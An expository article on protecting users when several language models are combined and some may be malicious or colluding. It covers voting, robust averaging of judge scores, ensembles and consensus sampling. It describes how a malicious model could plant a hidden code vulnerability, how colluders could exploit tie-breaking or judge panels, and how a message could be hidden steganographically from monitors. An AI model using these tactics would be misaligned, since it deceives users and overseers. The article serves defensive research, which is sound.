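# Combining several language models when some may be faulty or colluding: consensus sampling, its latency, its cost and its resistance to collusion

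## Faulty models, trusted aggregators and what a combined answer can guarantee

A user who does not fully trust any single language model can send the same request to several and combine their answers. The aim is to prevent a faulty or malicious minority of the models from deciding the result. Computer scientists worked out the theory for replicated processors around 1980, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

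Suppose that three models each write a function that reads an entry from a table, and that one of them may have planted a security vulnerability in its version. The user does not know which model did so, or whether any did. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses a similar case to show that a flaw in a long program can be provably hard to detect from the program alone. This is a worst-case result, and reviewers do catch planted flaws, but the user cannot count on it. Voting does not obviously help either, because the three programs, including the honest ones, will almost certainly all differ, leaving no majority.

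### Faults, safety and liveness

*Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) calls a component faulty once its behaviour departs from its specification. A component with a Byzantine fault may behave arbitrarily, which includes lying and coordinating with other faulty components. A component with a crash fault, such as a model whose server goes down, stops responding but never gives a false answer. (Schneider instead uses the term "fail-stop", which also requires that other components can detect the stop.) The model that planted the vulnerability has a Byzantine fault. A model that made a mistake also counts as Byzantine, because the term covers any false answer, whatever the cause.

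The user has k models and assumes that s of them are safe. The remaining a = k − s models may do anything. The user does not need to know which models are safe. The aggregator is the program or party that collects the outputs and computes the combined result.

A safety property rules out some bad event, such as the aggregator returning the program with the vulnerability. A liveness property guarantees that some good event eventually happens, such as the user getting a program. Either is easy to achieve alone. An aggregator that always abstains, meaning that it returns no answer because the models do not agree enough, is safe but useless. One that returns whichever program arrives first is live, but no safer than the model that wrote the program. Many designs therefore set a quorum, the number of matching votes or replies required before the protocol acts. Raising the quorum reduces the chance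 of a bad answer but increases the chance that the aggregator abstains.

### Who does the counting

How many members a group needs to tolerate *a* faults depends on the kind of fault and on who counts the votes. Papers on distributed systems usually write *f* instead of *a*, so the thresholds below appear there as 2*f* + 1 and 3*f* + 1.

| Setting | Members needed for a faults | For one fault |
|---|---|---|
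| Crash faults only, any reply accepted | a + 1 | 2 |
| Byzantine faults, trusted aggregator, all honest members give the same answer | 2a + 1 | 3 |
| Byzantine faults, members agree among themselves, unsigned messages | 3a + 1 | 4 |
| The same with signed messages, where members can detect a missing message | 2a + 1 | 3 |
| The same with signed messages, where delays have no known limit | 3a + 1 | 4 |

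If members fail only by crashing, every reply that arrives is correct, so one working member is enough. A trusted aggregator needs an honest majority to tolerate Byzantine faults. If 2a + 1 members answer and a of them are faulty, the a + 1 honest members all give the correct answer and outvote the rest. The aggregator can stop waiting once it has a + 1 identical replies because, as Schneider points out, at least one of them must come from an honest member.

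All of this assumes that the aggregator works. If a single voter combines the answers, its failure alone can ruin the result. When the answer goes to a client inside the system, Schneider's remedy is to make the voter part of that client, so that the voter is faulty exactly when the client is. A user who runs a short vote-counting program on their own machine is in roughly that position, unlike one who asks another language model to pick the winner. *SoK*, a survey by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, lists the coordinator among the shared components that an attacker may control.

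Without a trusted aggregator, the members have to agree among themselves, and an honest majority is no longer enough. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, show why with three generals, one of whom is a traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants. Loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and it must be the commander's if he is loyal. If Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" but Lieutenant 2 reports receiving "retreat", either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 can't tell which, because he sees the same messages in both cases. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants follow different orders by sending "attack" to one and "retreat" to the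 other.

A fourth general resolves this, because each lieutenant can then take the majority of three reports. Lamport and colleagues extend the three-general impossibility to larger groups by reduction. If 3*a* generals could cope with *a* traitors, then three generals could cope with one, by each simulating a third of the larger group. In a note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one of them being faulty.

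Signatures help because Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order from the commander, and a commander who signs two conflicting orders reveals himself as a traitor. According to Lamport, 2a + 1 processors are then enough. But this number depends on timing. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol for replicas (copies of one service on separate machines) that communicate over a network like the Internet, and it needs 3a + 1 replicas even with signatures. With k replicas, the group must be able to proceed after k − a replies, because the a faulty ones may never answer. But the silent replicas may be honest and merely slow, in which case a of the replies received come from faulty replicas. The k − 2a honest replies must still outnumber the a faulty ones, so k > 3a.

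Voting with a trusted aggregator avoids this bound, and so does consensus sampling, the algorithm of Kalai and colleagues, in which the aggregator compares the probabilities that the models assign to a candidate. The models never have to reach agreement among themselves. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), by Patel, Surendira and colleagues, gives a more doubtful justification for requiring 2a + 1 models. It treats the errors of language models as crash faults because they are incorrect but not adversarial. But a wrong answer is not a crash fault. If it were, a + 1 models would be enough and the aggregator could accept any reply. The threshold in that system holds because a trusted program counts the votes, and it would also hold against malicious models as long as the honest ones give matching answers.

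### When the members are language models

Language models do not meet that last condition. Lamport and colleagues state that majority voting assumes all nonfaulty processors produce the same output, and Castro and Liskov require their replicas to be deterministic. The software that runs a language model normally draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Patel and colleagues also cite limited numerical precision as a cause. The outputs of differently trained models differ more.

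Many answers can also be worded correctly in more than one way. An aggregator that compares text character by character would treat "12 March" and "March 12th" as different answers. Patel and colleagues deal with this by grouping answers by meaning, using a numerical measure of similarity, and taking the largest group. This seems reasonable for a date or an invoice total, although the user then has to trust the similarity measure too. It looks much less promising for the three programs, because a program with a planted flaw may differ from a sound one by a single character, and a measure of overall meaning could easily put both in the same group.

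Faults are also harder to define for language models. No specification settles which of many acceptable programs a model should write, and even a well-behaved model will occasionally write a bad one. Kalai and colleagues therefore work with risk, the probability that a model or a combined system produces an output in a given set of unsafe outputs. A safe model in this sense has a very low risk, but not zero risk. A classical protocol guarantees the correct result as long as no more than a certain number of members are faulty, whereas a method that combines language models can at best guarantee a risk not much higher than that of its safe members. If those members all produce unsafe outputs for some prompt, the combination will too.

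Honest members can also make the same errors. The classical designers Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently and recommend a different implementation, operating system, root password and administrator for each one. They concede in their conclusion that the method still "cannot mask a software error that occurs at all replicas". Language models that share training data or sources of evidence are unlikely to err independently, and correlated errors (errors on the same questions more often than independence would predict) make a majority vote less reliable even without collusion.

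The theorems also assume that a loyal general executes the algorithm correctly. This is a safe assumption when a conventional program counts the votes, but it may not hold when the models run the protocol themselves. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each model instance in groups of 4, 8 or 16 a starting number and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. The game stopped when two-thirds of the group voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs with no faulty members ended in valid agreement. Most failures were of liveness, meaning that the group ran out of time, and groups seldom settled on a corrupted value. The experiment used two small models from one family, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and the larger did far better (67.4% against 15.8%), so the results are weak evidence of how current frontier models would perform. They do show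 that a theorem that assumes correct execution does not automatically apply to models that are given the algorithm in a prompt.

### Output distributions and scoring passes

If honest models rarely produce the same text, the aggregator can ask for something more informative than the text: how probable each model makes it. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text y for a prompt x is the product of these next-token probabilities:

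p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model's output distribution for a prompt gives the probability of each possible text. It depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings.

The function in the opening case checks that an index stays inside the table with a fragment of three tokens, "i", "<" and "n". If an honest model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the fragment has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. Replacing "<" with "<=" would let the program read one entry past the end of the table, which is a classic vulnerability. If the honest model gives "<=" a probability of 0.02 and the other two probabilities stay the same, the flawed fragment has probability 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.0171. A malicious model might give "<=" a probability of 0.7, raising the fragment's probability to 0.5985, 35 times the honest figure. This gap is easy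 to see even when the flaw itself is hard to spot in a long program.

A whole program has a tiny probability. If each of 500 tokens has probability 0.8, the text has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹. Two models are therefore very unlikely to write the same program by chance, and software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them. The useful information is in the ratio of the probabilities that different models assign to the same program.

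To obtain such a probability, the aggregator needs a scoring pass, in which a model processes an existing text and returns the probability it assigns to that text, without generating anything. Generation is slow because each token must exist before the model can compute the next. In a scoring pass all the tokens are already there, so a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can process them in parallel. An ordinary chat interface returns only text, which a user can vote on but not score. When the probabilities come from someone else's server, a Byzantine member can report any number.

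### What the aggregator combines, and at what price

Methods differ in the material that they combine:

- finished answers, on which the aggregator takes a vote or, where they are numbers, a robust average;
- the probabilities that the models assign to a candidate text;
- messages that the models exchange before they decide;
- the steps of a reasoning trace, the written intermediate work that a model produces before its answer.

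Two of the three quantities used to compare them are time to answer and total computation. Time to answer runs from the request to the combined result. Total computation covers everything that all the models process, including scoring passes and drafts that the aggregator throws away. Total computation can increase much more than time to answer, because models can work in parallel. Castro and Liskov found that their replicated file system was only 3% slower than an unreplicated one, although every replica executed every request. Patel and colleagues, who work for a company that builds such agents, report 47% more latency for 5 to 13 times as many model calls.

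The remaining quantity is the largest coalition size a for which a method's guarantee still holds. It may differ between safety and liveness. For consensus sampling, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound on risk that holds even if only one of the k models is safe, but in that case the other models can force the system to abstain every time. Their guarantee that the system will usually return an answer requires a majority of the models to be safe and the safe models to give substantial probability to the same outputs.

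## Voting on finished answers and robust averaging of scores

The simplest way to combine models is to give each one the same request and have it answer without seeing the others' work. The aggregator then takes a vote or, if the answers are numbers, an average.

### Counting votes

In a majority vote, the aggregator extracts the final answer from each output, groups equivalent answers, and returns the largest group's answer if that group reaches the quorum. Otherwise it abstains. Many systems skip the quorum and return the most frequent answer even if fewer than half of the models gave it. Voting theorists call this plurality voting, but papers on language models usually call it majority voting too.

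Wang and colleagues popularized the method for language models in 2022 under the name self-consistency. They sampled several reasoning traces from one model and took the most common final answer. Patel and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K by 17.9 points. Sampling one model repeatedly reduces random errors but does not protect against a malicious model, since every vote comes from that model.

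Suppose that seven different models answer a yes-or-no question, and that each is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The majority is correct if at least four are right. Writing C(7,4) for the number of ways to choose four models out of seven, the probability is:

C(7,4) × 0.8⁴ × 0.2³ + C(7,5) × 0.8⁵ × 0.2² + C(7,6) × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 + 0.8⁷ = 0.115 + 0.275 + 0.367 + 0.210 = 0.967

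Now let two of the seven collude and always give the wrong answer. The correct answer still needs four votes, which must come from the five honest models:

C(5,4) × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.737

This is worse than asking one honest model, but a user who doesn't know which models are honest would do even worse by picking one of the seven at random (5/7 × 0.8 = 0.571). With three colluders, all four honest models have to be right, and the probability of a correct result falls to 0.8⁴ = 0.41. The 2a + 1 threshold allows for three faulty members out of seven only if honest members always give the correct answer. If they are right only 80% of the time, the vote degrades before the faulty models reach a majority.

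A higher quorum changes wrong answers into abstentions:

| Matching votes required | All seven honest: correct / wrong / abstain | Two colluding: correct / wrong / abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.967 / 0.033 / 0 | 0.737 / 0.263 / 0 |
| 5 | 0.852 / 0.005 / 0.143 | 0.328 / 0.058 / 0.614 |
| 6 | 0.577 / 0.0004 / 0.423 | 0 / 0.007 / 0.993 |

Requiring five votes instead of four cuts the colluders' success rate from 26% to 6%, but the user then gets no answer most of the time. Requiring six lets the two colluders block every correct answer by voting against it.

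Voting also needs a rule for ties, and colluders can exploit a predictable one. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, describe an attack that they found on their own protocol. Ten agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim. The eight honest ones split 5–3 in favour of "insufficient", and two malicious ones vote "support", producing a 5–5 tie. The quorum is only five votes, so both answers qualify, and the protocol selects "support" because its published specification breaks ties by the order in which it lists the labels. Xu and colleagues now require the winner to lead by at least one vote, which reduced the share of rounds that ended in a decision by no more than two percentage points.

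### Deciding which answers match

"Yes" and "no" votes are easy to count, but with free text a person or program has to judge which answers mean the same. An error in that judgement can change the winner even if no model changes its answer. With seven models again, four honest ones might give the correct answer in different words while three colluders give an identical wrong one. If the honest answers are split into two groups of two, the colluders win a plurality vote 3–2–2. With a quorum of four, the aggregator abstains. Grouping too coarsely can put a wrong answer in the correct group, where it adds to that group's count and may even be the version that the aggregator returns.

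Similarity is also not transitive. "About 40" is close to "40 to 45", which is close to "about 45", but a user may not accept the first and last as the same answer. The aggregator still has to divide the answers into groups. If it uses another language model to do this, that model can determine which answer wins by merging or splitting groups, so it must be as trustworthy as the vote counter.

Xu and colleagues tested how well automatic judgements of meaning resist an attacker. Their malicious agents gave the same verdict as the honest majority but corrupted the reasoning behind it. The researchers used a text encoder, a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers, and measured the distance between texts as an angle. The cutoff for accepting a text as equivalent was 0.65 radians. A tenth of the honest texts lay more than 0.992 radians from the honest centre, while the attacks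 had median distances of only 0.58 to 0.85. The honest texts varied more than the attackers needed to deviate, so 90% of the most evasive attacks fell inside the cutoff.

When set to reject 5% of honest texts, the encoder caught between 0% and 8% of the attacks. A rule based on shared wording, which needs no training, caught 38% to 80%, but an attacker who knows the rule can presumably copy the expected wording. A stricter output format helped more, because it reduced the spread among honest agents twenty-fold and left the attacks as far away as before. When a user controls the request, asking for a date in a fixed format or an answer from a list is therefore a better first step than trying to improve the similarity measure.

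### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel and colleagues designed the Six Sigma Agent to make this kind of voting practical for long business tasks. A planning module breaks the task into small steps, each of which should have one correct output. Several models carry out each step in parallel, and an aggregator takes a vote on their outputs. When the vote is contested, the aggregator collects more outputs, up to 13 in total.

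Small steps make answers easier to compare, but they also give errors more chances to occur. If each step is right 95% of the time, a workflow of 100 steps finishes without an error only 0.6% of the time. With five independent votes on each step, a majority is wrong with probability

C(5,3) × 0.05³ × 0.95² + C(5,4) × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

and the same workflow succeeds about 89% of the time. Patel and colleagues give the error per step as 0.11%. For the version that scales up to 13 models they report 3.4 errors per million, the "Six Sigma" target from manufacturing. Confirming such a rate by direct count, at 95% confidence, would take nearly 900,000 checked steps without a single error.

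The paper treats wrong answers as crash faults, but the 0.11% comes from a formula in which failed models cast wrong votes. If models crashed 5% of the time instead of answering wrongly, a step would fail only when all five went silent, which has probability 0.05⁵, or about 0.3 per million. Five models would already beat the Six Sigma target by a factor of ten, and there would be no reason to add more.

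A malicious model would make the result worse, because the formula assumes that every model errs only 5% of the time. If one of the five models always votes for a wrong answer, and honest errors fall on the same answer, as they must on a two-choice question, two errors among the four honest models are enough for a wrong majority. The failure rate rises from 0.12% to 1.4%, and with two such models it reaches 14%. On a fixed panel of 13, one such model raises the rate from about 1 to about 11 per million, well above the target.

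The headline figures rest on three stated assumptions: models err independently, each is wrong less than half the time, and models that err seldom choose the same wrong answer. Patel and colleagues justify independence by pointing to different random seeds and sampling temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). But different seeds do not remove a misconception that a model has learned, and different models can share one. In the extreme case where all five fail on the same steps, the error rate stays at 5% however many votes the aggregator collects. The paper assumes that the chance of all erring models agreeing is at most 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of possible outputs. On a two-choice question this limit is 1, so it rules nothing out. The design is sensible for routine extraction tasks with well-chosen steps, but its reliability figures should not be applied where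 even one model is malicious.

### Averaging scores when some are corrupt

Models often return numbers instead of labels, particularly when they judge other models' outputs. Suppose an aggregator asks five models to rate a program's security from 0 to 10. Four honest models give 6, 7, 7 and 8, but the fifth score is corrupt. The fifth model may have deliberately given a 0, or the program that reads its output may have wrongly turned "10/10" into 100.

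The mean adds the scores and divides by five. The median takes the middle score. A trimmed mean discards the extremes, here the highest and lowest scores, and averages the rest. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. It differs from the ordinary median only when each judge gives several scores at once.

| Method | Result if the fifth score is 0 | Result if it is 100 | Corrupt scores that can move the result without limit |
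|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6 | 25.6 | 1 of 5 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.67 | 7.33 | 2 of 5 |
| Median | 7 | 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Geometric median | 7 | 7 | 3 of 5 |

The last column gives the breakdown point of each method, the smallest share of corrupt inputs that can move the result arbitrarily far. As the panel grows, this share approaches zero for the mean and one half for both medians. A trimmed mean breaks down once the corrupt scores at one end outnumber the scores it discards there, so the user has to guess the number of corrupt judges in advance.

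Below the breakdown point, faulty scores can still move the result, but only by a limited amount. If two colluders both report 0 alongside honest scores of 6, 7 and 8, the median drops from 7 to 6, the lowest honest score. A program that needed a 7 to pass would now fail. If the scale's limits are enforced, the mean is also less fragile than its breakdown point suggests, since one judge out of five can shift it by at most two points on a scale of ten.

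When each judge gives several scores, such as one for correctness and one for clarity, taking a separate median for each attribute ignores how a judge's scores combine. A judge who gives 0 for one and full marks for the other may look unremarkable on each scale, yet lie far from every other judge overall. The geometric median is based on distance across all attributes together. It has no closed formula in two or more dimensions, so a program approximates it. The program starts from the mean, weights each judge by the inverse of their distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted average and repeats. With one score per judge, and scores of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 100, the estimate goes from 25.6 to 12.5 to 8.5 and then towards 7, as the outlier loses weight at each step.

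### RoPoLL and panels of model judges

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, apply the geometric median to panels of language-model judges, whose scores are usually just averaged. They assume each judge gives an honest but noisy score most of the time and an arbitrary score otherwise. The average can then be biased by any amount, however many judges there are, because a corrupt score can be made large enough to offset its smaller weight in a larger panel.

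A geometric fact that they take from earlier statistical work is the most useful part of the theory for a small panel. If no more than a share α of the judges (below one half) lie further than a distance r from the true scores, the geometric median lies within

r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of the truth, wherever the remaining judges are. For one corrupt judge out of three, the factor is 1.15. For two out of five it is 1.34, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half.

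The main theorem adds random noise to this setting, and its guarantee is much weaker for panels of practical size. Its error bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), where N is the number of judges and β is a safety margin that must stay below one half. For the three-judge panels in the experiments, this guaranteed probability is at most 31%, even if the judges are independent. Acharya and colleagues concede that the version for correlated judges is uninformative at this size. The error bound also does not shrink as the panel grows. In their conference abstract, Acharya and colleagues claim that the error converges at a rate proportional to 1/√N, which is stronger than what the theorem in the full paper establishes. Their lower bound, by contrast, implies that no method of combining the scores can guarantee an error that falls to zero when a fixed share of the judges is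 corrupt.

The experiments used 13 openly available models with 4 to 675 billion parameters, three benchmarks with reference scores from people or GPT-4, and panels of three judges. The researchers replaced 0% to 50% of the individual scores with corrupt ones and measured the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical distance from the reference scores that gives large errors extra weight.

The geometric median improves most on the average when an attack inserts extremely large scores. On the HelpSteer 2 benchmark, with 40% of scores corrupted, the average had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2, a ratio of 540. But HelpSteer 2 scores range from 0 to 4, so an error of 9.2 also makes the result useless. With 40% corruption, at least two of the three judges are corrupt in 35% of cases, which is beyond the geometric median's breakdown point. A line of code that rejects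 scores outside the scale would stop this attack with either method.

A more informative test kept the corrupt scores within the scale by setting each attribute at random to its minimum or maximum. With 30% corruption on the same benchmark, a panel with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the mean. A single judge with 675 billion parameters, corrupted equally often, had an error of 1.55. When the corrupt judges returned all zeros or mirror-image scores, the two averages stayed within 0.3 of each other on the panel where the researchers compared them. Without corruption, the geometric median's error was 0.9% higher than the mean's in the median case and 6.4% higher at worst.

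That is a small drawback given the protection against a single bad judge, and judges do fail even without an attack. The smallest judge failed to produce a readable score for 33% of the prompts in one multilingual test, although the average failure rate across all judges was 0.6% on HelpSteer 2. However, the main experiments used only artificial corruption, applied to each score separately. An attacker who controlled the same two of three judges throughout would defeat the median every time. Larger panels raise the number of judges an attacker needs, but a fourth judge improved accuracy very little because the judges' errors were correlated.

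### Combining models before the answer is finished

Voting and averaging use only the models' final outputs. Some methods combine the models while the answer is still being written. One family averages the models' next-token probabilities at every step and continues with a token from the combined distribution. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the software first has to match their vocabularies, and it makes mistakes. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a mismatch between "rine" and "r" led two models to misspell "epinephrine".

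The correction, CoRE, reduces a token's weight when one model's probability for it differs sharply from the average. It also gives more weight to models that are confident and agree with the others. CoRE raised scores on six benchmarks by an average of 1.3 points with two models and 2.8 points with three. It is meant to be robust to vocabulary mismatches and weak models, but it can make matters worse if a model is malicious.

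This is because CoRE measures confidence by dividing a model's weight by the entropy of its next-token distribution, a measure of uncertainty that approaches zero as the model becomes certain. Suppose two honest models give the correct token a probability of 0.9, with the rest on one other token, and a malicious model gives a flawed token 0.999. The malicious model then receives about 95% of the total weight, and CoRE chooses the flawed token even after its penalty for disagreement, whereas a plain average would have chosen the correct one.

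Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, go further and claim that a correct minority can prevail over a corrupted majority. They first prove that no vote on final labels can do this. Suppose a rule treats all models and all answers alike, and three of five models answer A while two answer B. A rule that protects against a corrupted minority must favour A. But the ballots are the same when the three models answering A are corrupted, so the rule favours A in that case too, even if B is correct.

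In their alternative, five models take turns extending one shared answer, each adding up to 100 tokens. An honest model can point out a mistake, and the next model then continues from the corrected text. The system produces five such answers and takes a vote on them. Across five models and six reasoning benchmarks, this was on average 25.1 points more accurate than ordinary voting when three or four of the five members were corrupted. On a task about tracking swapped objects, the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B with three corrupted members rose from 0.8% to 89.1%. When only one or two members were corrupted, the average difference was 0.1 points, but individual results varied widely, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost 17.1 points on one mathematics benchmark.

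These recoveries are impressive, but they depend on what "corrupted" means. In the main experiment, a corrupted member was an ordinary model with a sentence added to its prompt expressing confidence in a particular wrong answer. It still reasoned about the question and could change its answer. With all five members corrupted this way, Llama-4-Scout still answered 78% of the object-tracking questions correctly. In a stronger version, the prompt told the model to choose the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern of recovery in that version, but its size depended on the model.

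Their theoretical result assumes this kind of cooperation. With three corrupted members, progress is guaranteed on average only if two honest turns improve the shared reasoning by more than three corrupted turns can damage it. They argue that this might hold because models tend to go along with the existing text, so a sound correction restrains even a corrupted member. In a test on 32 questions, an honest turn within a full round raised the log-odds of the correct answer over the planted one by 0.352 on average, while a corrupted turn lowered them by only 0.047. A full round helped on average, but only about 57% of rounds improved the answer. A direct test of whether earlier corrections restrain corrupted members was inconclusive.

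A member with a true Byzantine fault can write that a correction was mistaken, or it can end the answer. Under the published algorithm, generation ends when any speaker produces an end marker, so a malicious member can write the wrong final answer on its first turn and stop there. In the 32-question test, an answer took about 25 turns on average, and every member gets a turn within the first five. One malicious model out of five could therefore usually decide all five shared answers, and the final vote would return its wrong answer. Ordinary voting among five models tolerates two malicious ones if the other three are correct.

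## Consensus sampling: the algorithm and its risk bound

Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling for cases where nobody can see what is wrong with a text, in which neither voting nor taking turns on a shared answer helps. The aggregator seldom returns an answer that only a minority of the models would be likely to write, and it does this without judging whether answers are safe.

### Flaws that nobody can see in the text

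One such flaw is a planted vulnerability, and another is a message hidden in something that looks ordinary, a practice called steganography. Kalai and colleagues imagine a user who asks for a picture of a cat and gets one that looks normal but carries harmful instructions. Cryptographers have built steganographic schemes whose output no efficient test can tell from innocent output without a secret key. Paraphrasing a text often destroys a hidden message, but some schemes survive it. Others tie the message to the text's meaning, so nobody can remove it without changing that meaning.

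Classical methods for detecting hidden messages compare a suspicious signal with a known distribution of innocent ones. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody can know this distribution for a language model's reasoning. Consensus sampling uses the other models as a substitute for it. Kalai and colleagues observe that a generative model can calculate how likely it would have been to produce a particular picture of a cat, which a person can't do for their own drawings.

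Suppose that a malicious model always writes texts that encode a certain 40-bit key. An honest model whose output does not depend on the key has a chance of about 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in a trillion, of writing a text that decodes to it. Together, the texts that encode the key are therefore about a trillion times more probable under the malicious model than under the honest one. A low score from one model is a reason not to return a text, but it does not prove that another model is malicious, because two honest models may have different styles. An aggregator that rejects low-scoring texts therefore also rejects some good answers.

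The idea comes from work on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) wanted to stop a model from reproducing works in its training data. Their method splits the data in two so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, then trains a model on each half. For each copyrighted work, at least one model has never seen it. Their CP-Δ algorithm then gives each text a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities.

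In one example, each of two models outputs a different memorised work half the time, and otherwise both draw from the same distribution of ordinary text. Each memorised work has zero probability under the model that wasn't trained on it, so the combined model never produces either work, only the ordinary text that both models share.

Sampling long texts directly from this combined distribution is hard because the correct proportions depend on a sum over every possible text. Vyas and colleagues therefore describe a second algorithm, which draws a text from one model and keeps it only if the probability that model assigns it is no more than a set multiple of the probability each reference model assigns it. Otherwise the algorithm draws again, with no limit on the number of attempts. This work assumes that the models have memorised something by accident, with no adversary involved. Kalai and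 colleagues extend the approach to *k* models, up to *a* of which may be malicious and may know exactly how the others will respond.

### The median as a first attempt

Suppose again that a user wants a function that reads an entry from a table, and assume, unrealistically, that only three programs are possible. Programs A and B are sound, and C contains a vulnerability. Models 1 and 2 are safe, and model 3 is malicious. The user doesn't know which model is malicious or which program is flawed, and assumes only that two (s = 2) of the three models (k = 3) are safe.

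| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the aggregator picks a model at random and returns its program, the user gets C with probability (0.01 + 0.01 + 1) / 3 = 0.34.

Kalai and colleagues introduce their method through the pointwise median. For each program, the aggregator takes the median of the three models' probabilities, which is 0.40 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.01 for C. These medians add up to 0.90, so dividing each by 0.90 gives a probability distribution, in which C has probability 0.011. The high probability that Model 3 assigns to C does not raise this figure, because the median does not depend on how far the highest value lies above the others.

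When a majority of the models are safe, the median probability for any output lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models give it. Since the median is never above the highest, the medians of all unsafe outputs add up to at most the sum of the safe models' risks. The medians of all outputs add up to at least the safe models' overlap, the probability mass that their distributions share, because each median is at least the lowest safe probability. The risk is therefore at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap, which here is 0.02 / 0.90 ≈ 0.022.

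This method has three shortcomings. First, no one knows how to sample efficiently from the median distribution. An aggregator could draw candidates and reject some of them, but this might take arbitrarily long when the sum of the medians is very small. Second, the guarantee depends on the overlap of the safe models, which the user cannot measure without knowing which models are safe. Third, the method requires a majority of the models to be safe. The risk bound for consensus sampling has none of these problems, but the aggregator must be allowed to abstain.

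### The algorithm

The user chooses s and R, the maximum number of rounds. In each round, the aggregator takes four steps:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and has that model generate a candidate answer.
2. It has all k models score the candidate.
3. It divides the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k.
4. It returns the candidate with a probability equal to this ratio. Otherwise it discards the candidate and starts the next round.

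If R rounds pass without an accepted candidate, the aggregator abstains.

The ratio never exceeds 1, because the s lowest values cannot have a higher average than the whole group. It equals 1 when all the models give the candidate the same probability, and it is close to 0 when nearly all the probability comes from a few models. With two models and s = 1, the average of the s lowest is the lower of the two probabilities, as in the copyright algorithm.

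The calculation for the three programs, with R = 4, is as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three probabilities | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Average of the two lowest | 0.20 | 0.245 | 0.01 |
| Chance of accepting the program if a model proposes it | 0.667 | 0.681 | 0.029 |
| Chance of returning it within four rounds | 0.401 | 0.491 | 0.020 |

Model 3 proposes C every time the aggregator picks that model, so C makes up 34% of the candidates. But the aggregator accepts C only 2.9% of the times it is proposed, so a round returns C with probability 0.34 × 0.029 = 0.01, the same probability that the safe models give it. A round returns A with probability 0.20 and B with probability 0.245. These three probabilities add up to Z = 0.455, the probability that a round accepts a candidate.

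The aggregator abstains if all four rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)⁴ = 0.545⁴ = 0.088. The user receives C with probability 0.020, one seventeenth of the risk of picking a model at random. A user who knew that models 1 and 2 were safe could halve this risk by asking either one.

A majority vote on one program from each model would also have returned C with a probability of 0.020, but it would have abstained 49% of the time, because the two safe models often choose different sound programs. Consensus sampling's advantage over voting grows with the number of acceptable answers. If both safe models spread their probability evenly over the same million sound programs, they write the same one only once in a million attempts, so a vote almost never succeeds. In consensus sampling, both models still give each of those programs equal support, so Z is about 0.5 and four rounds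 fail only 6% of the time. Real models differ much more than these two, so their distributions overlap less and the algorithm abstains more often.

### Why the bound holds

The calculation for C works for any output y. In general, all(y) is the average of all k probabilities of y, and low(y) is the average of the s lowest.

The aggregator picks the model at random, so a round proposes y with probability all(y). The aggregator then accepts y with probability low(y) / all(y). The chance that a given round returns y is the product of the two:

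all(y) × low(y) / all(y) = low(y)

The average probability that any group of s models assigns to y is at least low(y), because low(y) is the average of the s lowest values. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the chance that a round returns something unsafe is at most the group's average risk. This bound holds for every group of s models, including the s safest, and the aggregator does not need to know which those are.

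Each round gives an unsafe output one chance to get through, and there are at most R rounds. Therefore:

risk of the combined system ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

In the example the bound is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, and the actual risk is 0.020.

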